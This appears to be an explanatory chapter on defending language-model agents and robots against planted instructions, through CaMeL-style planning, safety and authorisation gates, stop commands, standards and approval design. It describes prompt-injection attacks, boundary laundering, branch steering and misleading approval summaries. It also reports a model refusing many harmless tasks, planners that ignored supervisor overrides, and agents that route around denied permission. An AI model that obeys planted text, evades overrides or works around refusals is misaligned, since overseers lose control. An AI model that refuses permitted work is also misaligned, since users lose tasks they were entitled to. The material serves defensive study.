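If a planted instruction will eventually get past the model, a check outside the model has to block harmful actions, such as opening the medicine drawer. The usual design treats the language model's output as a proposal. A separate, conventional program compares each proposed action with fixed rules and either runs it or rejects it. This program doesn't interpret the notice on the wall or the plumber's message, so their wording can't change how it applies the rules. But the protection is only as good as the rules, and a rule that stops an attacker may also stop work the owner wanted done.

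### Giving the machine less to misuse

The simplest rule is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the tools and data its current task requires. To answer the plumber, the mail assistant needs to search the mailbox, read the calendar and send one reply. It doesn't need to delete messages, order goods or unlock the front door, so the program that runs it can withhold those tools until a task needs them. Similarly, a robot's language agent doesn't need the full control of the robot's computer that Qu and colleagues exploited in the Unitree humanoid.

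Such limits can also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. *Bounded Agents* (2026) restricted the authority that agents pass to one another and tested the result on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, strict limits lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points, and an interactive version lowered it by 8.6. The paper also examined attacks in which the model was already compromised. In 14 of the problem cases it analysed (78%), the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user's task, such as a change to a scheduled payment, so a permission for that type of action would allow both.

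*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly points out that an assistant allowed to send email can send private data in a plausible message. Withholding tools doesn't help when the attacker wants to use a tool that the task needs. In that case, the outside program has to check what data goes into the tool and where that data came from.

### Following data through an assistant

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. It builds on a design that Simon Willison had proposed two years earlier, with two language models that have different jobs. The planning model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes a short program for the whole task before anything opens a message. For the plumber, the program might look like this:

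```
message = find_latest_mail(from="plumber")
dates   = ask_reader("Which dates does he offer?", message)
day     = first_free_day(my_calendar, dates)
send_reply(message, "Please come on " + day)
```

The second model, which `ask_reader` calls, reads the message but has no tools. It can only return a value, in this case a list of dates. An ordinary interpreter runs the program line by line. If the message contains an order to forward the owner's bank statements, the order has no effect, because no line of the program forwards anything and the planning model never receives the order.

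The attacker can still corrupt a value. For example, the reading model might return a false date or account number. CaMeL therefore attaches two labels to every value, one for its sources and one for who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy, which may accept a new password only if it came from the user, for instance.

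Such policies can also block actions the user wants. In the plumber example, the free day comes from a private calendar that the plumber isn't entitled to read, so a strict policy would block the reply. The designer has to write an exception or let the user confirm the message.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of the tasks. Results with a small planning model look weaker. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, with no attack present and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner, and it completed 49. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't accomplish the task, and a stronger planner would probably reduce that number. At least 17 more failed because the policies blocked them, which a stronger planner wouldn't necessarily fix.

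CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the order of events, such as "scan a badge before opening the drawer". CaMeLoT adds support for such rules. It converts the planning model's program into a diagram of every path the program could take, then uses a standard verification tool to look for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it rejects the plan before any tool runs and sends the planning model an explanation of the violation. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in a test based on a computer security team's work, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result doesn't show how often such rules matter in practice.

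### When agents pass work to one another

The original CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a team of agents can obey a planted instruction even if every member runs CaMeL. Suppose a database agent's summary contains a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent puts that summary into a message to a third agent. The third agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planning model reads the planted instruction as part of a trusted request. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*.

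The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the request and the data through separate channels, much like the standard defence against SQL injection. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. This version has 97 harmless tasks and 949 task-attack pairs. They switched off the data policies, so the results measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance.

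| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

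Using CaMeL in each agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks GPT-4.1 completed by more than two-thirds, but the reduction for the much newer GPT-5.5 was about a quarter. Fable 5's figures are low throughout because it refused 52 of the harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the setting with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

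However, better models don't always avoid this drop in performance. On a second set of tasks, from industrial maintenance, GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 79.5%, while Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.9%. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. An unprotected agent that finds an empty file can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

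GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but there is still a reason to give up a quarter of the tasks to use it. These attacks were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues showed that near-zero success rates can rise quickly once attackers adapt. Better wording helps an attacker much less against CaMeL, because the planning model finishes writing the program before the hostile text arrives, and the same reasoning applies to attacks nobody has thought of yet.

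This protection depends on the interpreter keeping its labels correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which formalizes this kind of tracking, reports gaps in CaMeL's version. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe one gap in which a value can keep a trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined the value. Programmers can repair such gaps, unlike a language model's tendency to follow instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* also found that some kinds of task work only if the programmer relaxes the rules, and its language requires the programmer to declare each exception explicitly.

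### Planning without seeing the screen

Fixing the plan in advance is hardest when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, since it can't predict what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for whatever might happen, such as a window that is already open or a click that fails. Their plans for screen tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in a typical AgentDojo plan. About half of each screen-task plan was made up of fallbacks that never ran.

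The paper's main result is that the protected agent retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection. With protection, the agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 on the first attempt. For a user who can't tell which of the five attempts succeeded, or can't undo the others, the figure is closer to 28%.

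The plan may also contain a branch that suits the attacker. If false information on the screen leads the reading model to treat the branch's condition as met, the interpreter follows the branch, as the program specifies. The researchers call this *branch steering*, and it defeated both cross-checks they tried. Data policies are of little use here because they need actions with a clear meaning, such as "send mail to this address". A click at a certain point on the screen might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement.

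The same difficulty probably applies to vision-language-action models. They output a stream of joint movements that aren't labelled as actions such as "open the drawer", so a rule forbidding that action is hard to apply.

### A safety gate for robots

A robot needs a *safety gate*, a check outside the language model that asks whether an action is physically safe. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, divides this check into two stages. The designer first writes a few general rules, such as not to harm anyone. A language model that never receives the user's request then reads these rules together with a map of the robot's surroundings. It turns each rule into a precise condition, for example that the robot must not drive into the area where a person is standing. The full requirement is

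φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

where each φ is the condition derived from one rule and ∧ means "and". In the second stage, conventional software goes through the proposed plan step by step. If the plan satisfies φ_safe, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the software substitutes behaviour that does satisfy it.

The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour in simulation, with ten wordings of each in three types of surroundings, for a total of 210 runs per attack. Jailbreaks from RoboPAIR produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of runs without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see everything inside it. RoboGuard did not block any safe tasks. On a real Jackal robot, the same kind of attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on.

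Wang and colleagues later found that RoboGuard only halved the harm in a simulated household. The original test used three rules and seven behaviours chosen by one team, and a house full of objects may offer many more ways to do damage. RoboGuard's design also has a weakness, because only its second half is outside the language model. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies φ_safe, but a language model writes φ_safe and may leave something out. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one environment.

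Some later checks don't involve language. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes control barrier functions, which alter motor commands as little as possible to keep the robot within a set of safe states. Feng and colleagues also recommend hardware safeguards that act while the robot moves, because a check on the plan can miss false lidar or GPS signals. But a robot can pass all these checks while moving smoothly to the wrong nurses' station.

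### Safe but unauthorised

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, therefore add an *authorisation gate*, which asks whether an authorised person permitted the action. An action a, in state s at time t, runs only if

S(s, a) = 1 and a ∈ Π_M(s, t)

S is the safety gate's verdict, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that the mission M permits in state s at time t, and ∈ means that a belongs to this set. Neither condition implies the other.

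The mission is a structured record that software drafts from the operator's request. It lists the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits such as a maximum speed, and an expiry time. The operator checks the record and signs it with a secret digital key. The signature shows that the holder of the key approved exactly this record, and it becomes invalid if anyone later changes the record. The record also names one robot, so an attacker can't present it to a stronger machine, and contains a number that works only once, which prevents the reuse of an old mission.

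The language model can propose anything, but it cannot change the mission record. Software labels every piece of information with its source, such as operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, memory or model, and allows only named sources to change each field of the mission. Only an operator or supervisor whose identity the system has verified can change the destination, the object or the permission to record video, and only through a newly signed mission. A trusted sensor can update the robot's position or report an obstacle. Text from a camera can describe the surroundings but cannot change any field of the mission.

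Sorting by field is more precise than giving the model's whole input one trust score. That input may contain the operator's order, a stranger's notice and the model's own guesses, and a single score would assign the same level of trust to all three.

In the paper's main example, an operator authorises a hospital robot to take medicine package P₁ from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors, but it may not enter private offices, record video, swap the package or deliver to any other station. On the way, its camera captures a printed notice that Station 101 has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The language model treats this as an update and plans a new route.

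The route to Station 103 is clear and within the speed limit, so the safety gate accepts it. The authorisation gate compares the proposed destination with the signed one. They differ, and a camera has no power to change that field, so it rejects the action. The robot can then stop and ask the operator. The table applies the same mission to a few other actions:

| Proposed action | Safe? | Authorised? | Does it run? |
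|---|---|---|---|
| Carry P₁ along the public corridor towards Station 101 at 14:10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carry P₁ to Station 103 because of the notice | Yes | No: wrong destination | No |
| Carry P₁ towards Station 101 while someone is standing in the way | No | Yes | No |
| Film the notice as evidence | Yes | No: no permission to record | No |
| Hand over P₁ at Station 101 at 14:40 | Yes | No: the mission has expired | No |
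| Carry P₁ to Station 103 after the operator signs a new mission | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gate does not need to determine whether the notice is genuine, outdated or hostile. This is its main advantage over a detector, which would have to recognise an attack in an ordinary sentence about a closed station.

### The 240 trials

Chepuri and Srivastava tested whether real language models would propose such changes and whether the gate would stop them. They used two small models as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The planted text was meant to change the destination or the object, extend the robot's area, switch on an unnecessary tool, exceed a limit, or pass as an order. Half the trials used attacks from fixed templates, while in the rest a second model rewrote the attack after seeing the planner's response.

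| Planner | Followed a fixed attack | Followed a rewritten attack | Unauthorised actions the gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 23 of 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 86 of 86 |

The planners followed the planted change in 109 of the 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 actions. The other 131 trials provide no evidence about the gate, so the paper rightly leaves them out of its score. Qwen followed the attack far more often than Claude, but this didn't change what the gate let through. A hospital that replaced its planner with a weaker one would see more rejected actions and more interrupted errands, but the gate would enforce the same limits.

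In a separate check, the researchers wrote eleven actions by hand, making each one physically safe but unauthorised. A safety gate alone accepted all eleven, and both gates together rejected them all. Because the actions were designed this way, the result illustrates the difference between safety and authorisation but doesn't measure how often the two differ.

The result of 109 out of 109 is weaker evidence than it seems. Once software has written an action in standard form, the gate only has to compare fields, and a correct program will reject a wrong destination every time. The trials test that program well, but they are much weaker evidence about the earlier steps, in which a real system has to identify the package, find its own position and translate the planner's output correctly. No robot moved, and the researchers didn't connect the gate to a simulator.

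The evidence that the gate allows harmless actions is even weaker. It accepted all seven in the hand-written test, but a gate that rejects a third of harmless actions could do the same by chance. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary and plan larger tests with a simulator and with RoboGuard as the safety gate.

### What the gates cannot know

The design can fail when the mission leaves out a condition. In an early trial, the gate let a robot return to its base when it shouldn't have. The researchers had meant to allow this only when the battery was low, but the mission didn't include that condition. After they added it, the gate rejected the same action.

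Somebody therefore has to turn a spoken request into a correct mission. AuthGuard-R requires the operator to settle any ambiguity, such as which medicine and which nurse, before signing the record. A language model may draft the record. It does so before the robot has come across any notices, but it can still make mistakes, which the operator has to catch. Li and Porfirio found that people's own lists of steps can fail too, so a signature doesn't guarantee a good plan.

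A broad mission gives little protection even if it is correct. If the operator authorises delivery to "any station on this floor", the notice about Station 103 works, and both gates accept the result. Busy staff will be tempted to sign broad missions because narrow ones need changing more often. The ward could list two or three acceptable stations in advance, which would avoid some interruptions but let an attacker use a notice to choose among them.

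Both gates also depend on what the robot perceives. If it misidentifies another package as P₁, or wrongly registers its location as Station 101 instead of 103, the record matches and the delivery goes ahead. A barcode on the package and a fixed marker at each station would give the gates more dependable evidence than the model's reading of a camera image.

Another objection is that individually safe actions can add up to an unsafe result. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue this in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, and add that the same action can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another. This is compatible with Chepuri and Srivastava's proof that everything the robot does is authorised and safe if both gates work correctly, because the proof defines a safe course of action as one in which every step passes S. Suppose a robot stacks boxes on a trolley, and each box is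 light enough to pass. The tenth may still tip the trolley over, unless S takes account of the other nine. Designers can build such totals into S for the dangers they foresee. Ma and colleagues are right that a single check before the robot starts cannot be enough, which is a good reason to repeat the check before each action with fresh information about the surroundings.

The gates also do little against someone who only wants to stop the robot. The notice about Station 103 fails to redirect the medicine, but it may still leave the robot waiting in the corridor for an answer. AuthGuard-R allows a few emergency actions without a new mission, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe place or calling for help, but none of them gets the medicine to the patient.

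The gate also cannot distinguish a genuine change from a false one. If Station 101 really has closed, the robot still has to wait until the operator signs a new mission. The delay might be a minute on a well-staffed ward and an hour at night. Operators who receive too many of these requests may also approve them without reading them. For most deliveries, a short wait is better than a wrong delivery, but a hospital might decide otherwise for a drug that a patient needs at once.

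### How much flexibility survives

These designs keep much of the usefulness of ordinary language. A nurse can phrase the request however she likes, without learning a command format. She only has to check that the record on the screen matches what she meant, as in an army's back brief. The language model can still choose the route within the permitted area, steer around a trolley, answer questions and explain a delay. It can also act on a stranger's report of a closed corridor if the mission allows the detour.

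A robot or assistant whose program is written before it starts a task cannot take on new goals from what it reads or hears along the way. This matters little for a delivery robot, because the ward knows in advance where the medicine should go. It matters more for an assistant whose user says "do whatever the plumber asks", because nobody can write the program before reading the plumber's message.

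The pancake robot that downloads its recipe is an intermediate case. Its owner can't approve steps that the robot hasn't read yet, but can sign a mission that lists the permitted ingredients, the hob and a maximum temperature, and leave the rest to the recipe. A malicious recipe could still ruin the pancakes, but it couldn't make the robot unlock the back door.

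## Protecting the stop command and human approval

Chepuri and Srivastava's authorisation gate lets a robot stop without a newly signed mission, because someone may need to stop it quickly. That person could be a visitor who has seen a child behind the robot, so there is a good case for heeding a shouted warning from anyone. But a robot that heeds every warning will also stop for false ones, so an attacker who can't steal the medicine it is carrying could still prevent the medicine from reaching the patient.

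The two claims about language conflict most directly here. If a robot is stricter about which spoken warnings it accepts, fewer lies will stop it, but it will also ignore more genuine warnings.

### False warnings and a simulated home robot

Steinberg and Gal measured this conflict in April 2026. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 38B and Qwen3-VL 32B, all now out of date, each acted as the planner for a simulated home robot. Each model received a computer-generated picture of a room, seen from about half a metre above the floor, and a log of transcribed speech. It then chose from about 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping, alerting a person or acknowledging an instruction.

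The false warnings were a few words long and sounded like ordinary safety messages. They didn't ask for anything harmful or try to talk the model out of its rules. Steinberg and Gal call this a semantic denial of service, in which the attacker makes the robot unavailable through the meaning of the words alone.

They tested seven system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions to the model. One trusting prompt only introduced the robot as a household helper, and the other six were meant to make it more careful about what it heard. A *hard stop* meant the robot stopped altogether. *Disruption* also included false alerts to a person and replies that left the robot waiting. The table gives averages across the four models for the five phrases that caused the most stops.

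| What the prompt told the model to do about spoken warnings | Hard stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (the trusting prompt) | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check that the camera image agrees | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Continue cautiously and alert the operator if the scene looks normal | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Work through a list of checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% |
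| Ignore them all (the sceptical prompt) | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for several consistent warnings | 9.1% | 40.9% |

Results for the strongest phrases overstate the usual danger. Across all phrases, the models stopped for 9.6% to 40.4% of warnings under the trusting prompt. Without a warning, they stopped less than 0.5% of the time, so the warnings clearly caused the stops.

The averages also hide large differences between models. The instruction to check the camera image cut Gemini's hard stops from 71% to 13% but raised InternVL's from 45% to 71%. A developer who tested the prompt on Gemini and then switched to InternVL would have made the robot easier to stop.

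### Why disruption changed form

The sceptical prompt cut hard stops by more than four-fifths but disruption by less than half. Most of the difference came from Qwen, which stopped in only 10% of the trials but acknowledged the warning in another 88%. It typically noted the warning and said it would not act on it. This followed its instructions, but each acknowledgement took the place of a step in the household task.

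The result was similar in four-turn conversations. Under the sceptical prompt, hard stops ranged from 0% to 16.5% depending on the model, while disruption ranged from 31% to 79%, so counting only the hard stops would make the problem look nearly solved.

Disruption is an imprecise measure, however. It gives a robot that freezes the same score as one that spends a turn on a pointless reply. It also counts an alert to the operator as a failure, even though checking with a person may be the best response to an unconfirmed warning. Still, an operator who gets too many of these alerts would learn to ignore them.

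Some of the disruption was also unrelated to the attack. Qwen's rate under the sceptical prompt was 98%, only 31.5 percentage points higher than without a false warning, which implies that it wasted about two-thirds of its turns even when there was no false warning. But elsewhere the paper reports acknowledgement rates of only 5% to 25% for Qwen without an attack, so the true baseline is unclear.

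Although the models were trying to be safe when they stopped, removing much of the safety training from one model did not make it stop for fewer false warnings. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen from which other developers had removed this training by editing the model's internal weights. It stopped for 14.5% of the false warnings, compared with 13.8% for the original. The edited model also behaved erratically, and under most prompts it disrupted its own work in 65% to 95% of runs that contained no false warning. The researchers concluded that the weakness comes from a more basic tendency to follow instructions, though they tried this on only one model.

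### What happened to real warnings

A robot could resist every false warning by ignoring all speech, so the researchers also measured *hazard retention*, or how often a model still responded to spoken descriptions of a danger. Under the sceptical prompt, hazard retention was below 7% for all four models and 0.6% for GPT-5 Nano.

These alarming figures don't show how much the sceptical prompt changed the models' behaviour, because descriptions of a danger seldom stopped the models in the first place. In one comparison, a single description stopped them only 5.2% of the time, and Qwen's hazard retention was 1.6% in runs without an attack. The sceptical prompt can't have reduced a rate of 5% by much. The study therefore gives two reasons not to rely on such a model for emergencies: it stops for false warnings under one prompt, and it may miss real ones under any prompt.

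### Choosing between false stops and missed hazards

Suppose a robot hears ten false warnings and one real one in every 1,000 hours of work. Under Rule A, it stops for 68% of false warnings and 95% of real ones. Under Rule B, it stops for 12% of false warnings and 7% of real ones. The 68%, 12% and 7% figures are close to the results for the trusting and sceptical prompts. The 95% is an assumption about how well a trusting robot might work, and none of the four models came near it.

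| Per 1,000 hours | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| False stops | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Missed hazards | 0.05 | 0.93 |

If a missed hazard costs as much as c false stops, the total costs are 6.8 + 0.05c for rule A and 1.2 + 0.93c for rule B. They are equal when

c = (6.8 − 1.2) / (0.93 − 0.05) ≈ 6.4

Rule A is therefore better when a missed hazard is worse than about 6.4 false stops. A crushed hand is worse than seven interrupted errands, so a hospital would choose rule A. Rule A might not be better if the only hazard is a spilled drink.

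The answer depends heavily on how many false warnings there are and what share of real hazards rule A catches, which are the two hardest numbers to know. The next table shows the break-even cost when there are more false warnings, and when rule A catches only 20% of real hazards.

| False warnings for each real hazard | Break-even cost if A catches 95% | Break-even cost if A catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
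| 10 | 6.4 false stops | 43 |
| 100 | 64 | 431 |
| 1,000 | 636 | 4,308 |

An attacker controls the left-hand column, because leaving a loudspeaker playing near the robot can make rule A as disruptive as they like, until the staff switch to rule B or stop using the robot. The right-hand column shows that a trusting robot's false stops are justified only if it actually detects danger.

A false stop is also more disruptive the longer the robot stays stopped. If a nurse can look at the corridor and restart the robot in 20 seconds, the disruption is small, and rule A is attractive even with many false warnings. The disruption is much greater if a technician has to come from another building.

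### Better options than either rule

Both rules require a language model to judge from words alone whether a warning is true. Four other measures reduce the need for that judgement, but researchers have tested some more than others.

| Measure | What it does | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware stop button | Lets a person stop the motors without the language model | Industry has used such buttons for decades, and standards specify their reliability; Steinberg and Gal didn't include one |
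| Speaker verification before the model | Software compares the voice with those of authorised people before passing on the text | Steinberg and Gal tested only a prompt telling the model to do this |
| Independent sensors | Heat, smoke or contact sensors confirm or contradict the warning | Steinberg and Gal tested only a prompt telling the model to consult the camera image |
| Anyone may stop the robot, but only authorised people may restart or redirect it | Limits what a false warning can achieve | Chepuri and Srivastava tested the block on redirection, without a moving robot; neither study tested the whole arrangement |

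The voice prompt failed, still allowing a 57.8% hard-stop rate, but this is weak evidence about speaker verification because the model received only a transcript. Recognising a voice requires audio, so verification has to happen in or before the speech recogniser. Even there, a recording or synthetic copy of a voice may pass.

Speaker verification makes more sense for commands that restart or redirect a robot than for the stop command. A robot that stopped only for registered voices would ignore an unregistered visitor who saw a nurse's sleeve caught in its arm and told it to stop.

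Independent sensors help when a warning concerns something they can measure. The models in the study had no motor data, so they couldn't check a warning about overheating, but a conventional program with a temperature reading could check it in a fraction of a second. No sensor on the robot can check a warning about a child behind a closed door, so the robot has to stop or slow down without confirming it.

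The fourth measure is to limit what an attacker can gain from false stops, since some will happen. If a stranger's warning can only stop the robot, he can't use it to send the medicine to another ward, though he can still stop the robot repeatedly. Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that anyone close enough to do this could also unplug the robot or stand in its way, so the added danger from one person in one corridor is modest. The danger is greater if a single loudspeaker can halt a whole fleet, or if an attacker can remotely play sound through equipment in the building.

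Stopping can also be dangerous. A drone can't safely cut its motors in the air, and a robot that freezes in a fire door blocks everyone behind it. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what "stop" means for each machine, such as landing, setting down a load or moving to the side of the corridor.

### What standards and law require

Engineers settled much of this for ordinary machinery long ago. The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose two parts cover the robot itself and its installation. The current edition dates from February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the committee responsible for robot standards, it distinguishes three kinds of stop:

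- An *emergency stop* ends all hazardous movement when a person operates it.
- A *protective stop* ends the hazardous movement that a safety device, such as a light barrier, is there to control.
- A *normal stop* halts the robot safely at the end of a shift, for example, without dropping what it holds. It is partly meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop for this.

The standard also sets default performance levels, which specify on a scale from a to e how reliably a safety function must work. The default is level c for an emergency stop and level d for a protective stop, but a designer may choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment. A language model that stops for 68% of warnings under one prompt and 12% under another is not comparably reliable.

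The standard does not cover the robots that most need to detect strangers' warnings. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the European version of the first part, excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. It is written for workplaces closed to the public that admit only working adults. A manufacturer of hospital delivery robots can use its stop functions but can't claim that the standard was written for hospitals.

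European law reaches further. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes many household appliances, so a home robot may fall outside it, but it has no general exclusion for hospitals. Its requirements for stopping and starting include these:

1. The stop control takes priority over the start controls.
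2. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command.
3. Most machines need an emergency stop that is clearly visible, quick to reach and available in every operating mode.
4. An emergency stop stays engaged until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it only permits a restart and must not cause one.
5. Starting the machine, or restarting it after any stop, takes a deliberate action on a control. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this creates no hazard.

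The Regulation makes stopping a robot easier than starting it, but it doesn't say that only authorised people may press the start button. The designer has to add that restriction so that anyone can stop the robot but only a few people can restart it. A spoken stop command can't replace the emergency stop, because the Regulation requires a visible control, but offering one as well can help someone who can't reach the button.

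The Regulation also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by outsiders that lead to a hazardous situation. The law does more to protect people from the robot than to keep the robot working. It would clearly cover a planted notice that makes a robot arm swing at someone, but it may not cover a false warning that leaves a robot standing in a corridor, because a delay is usually not a hazard.

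Its rules on oversight require autonomous machines to stay within their defined task and space, let people correct them at all times, and tell operators in a way they can understand what they are going to do and why. Autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and stop the machine remotely, according to HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment.

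On 7 September 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the new ISO 10218 to the official list of standards for the old directive. Manufacturers who follow a listed standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. But the Commission will repeal that list on 20 January 2027, when the directive ends, so the listing lasts less than five months. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, though the general safety requirements apply in the meantime.

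### Testing whether a robot obeys its supervisor

A stop button works only if it bypasses the planner. But a supervisor who wants to change the robot's task instead of cutting its power has to go through the planner. The *EmbodiedGovBench* benchmark (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring how well people can control a robot rather than how well it does its job. In 25 simulated household scenarios, a supervisor intervened partway through a task to stop the robot, change its limits or end a sequence of actions.

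The researchers compared four simulated planners. Two imitated SayCan and Code as Policies, one was designed only to finish the task, and one added a filter that checked permissions and monitored for overrides.

| Planner | Overrides detected | Overrides obeyed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan style | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Task success only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Code as Policies style | 56% | 40% | 92% |
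| With the added filter | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The two planners that ignored every override completed every task. A buyer who compared only completion rates would have chosen a robot that nobody could interrupt. The completion rate in the last row is low partly because a robot that obeys an order to stop often can't finish its task.

The 0% results were inevitable because the researchers gave those planners no means of detecting an override. The planners were also simplified imitations of the original systems. The perfect score rests on only 25 scenarios, too few to rule out a failure rate of about 11%. Two of the benchmark's other measures make the planners that did nothing look better than they were, giving them 100% for override integrity and a response delay of zero.

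Qin and colleagues had a genuine supervisor issue every override, so they didn't test whether a planner could tell a real supervisor from an impostor. Steinberg and Gal tested only false warnings. A hospital needs to run both tests on the same robot, because a planner could pass the first by obeying everybody or the second by obeying nobody. It should also repeat the override test after exposing the robot to hostile text, because the Black Hat team described a failure in which a robot later ignored its operator.

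### What an approval request should show

Stopping a robot prevents further harm once someone has noticed a problem. An approval request lets a person prevent harm before it starts, but only if it includes what they need to know.

Many approval requests don't show users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a one-line request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains.

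*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a complete description of an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose an assistant asks to share a folder with the plumber. That is harmless if the folder holds photographs of a leaking pipe, but not if the assistant copied bank statements into it five minutes earlier. The request needs to describe the result of the whole sequence, for example, that the plumber will be able to read nine files, three of which came from the bank.

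For the hospital robot and the notice about Station 103, a useful request would give the nurse five facts:

- what will change: package P₁ will go to Station 103 instead of Station 101
- why: a printed notice says Station 101 has closed
- where the reason came from: the robot's camera, with a picture of the notice
- whether anyone can undo it: yes, until somebody takes the package
- what happens if she refuses: the robot waits where it is

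Conventional software should write the first, third and fourth lines from the proposed action and its provenance. If the language model wrote the whole request, whoever planted the notice might influence the description as well as the plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks, in which a harmless-looking summary persuades a reviewer to approve a harmful action.

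The software must also carry out exactly the action that the person approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* uses the term *approval laundering* for cases where the executed action differs from the approved one. The signed mission records from the previous section prevent this.

When someone refuses a command, the system should not pursue the same purpose by other means. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies them permission. This helps when a file is locked, but it could also lead an agent to work around its owner's refusal. For example, if a nurse refuses the change to Station 103, the robot should not ask a porter to carry the package there.

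### When approval becomes a habit

People have long approved requests without reading them. Research on phone apps in 2012 found that few users paid attention to permission screens or understood them, and a 2010 study found that people tended to accept dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. AI agents add to the problem by asking for approval much more often.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates reviewer fatigue with two systems, one that sends its reviewer five requests a day and one that sends five hundred. The first reviewer reads all five carefully. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and clicks "approve" automatically, so a malicious action late in the day gets through. This is an example rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic supports it. Even at ten seconds each, 500 requests take 83 minutes a day, and ten seconds isn't long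 enough to work out what a setup script does.

Many users respond by switching the requests off. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had let the agent act without asking. The reports include only cases in which something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an Anthropic finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. Some of them have apparently moved from checking every step to watching the work, which suits tasks they can still stop and reverse much better than it suits payments.

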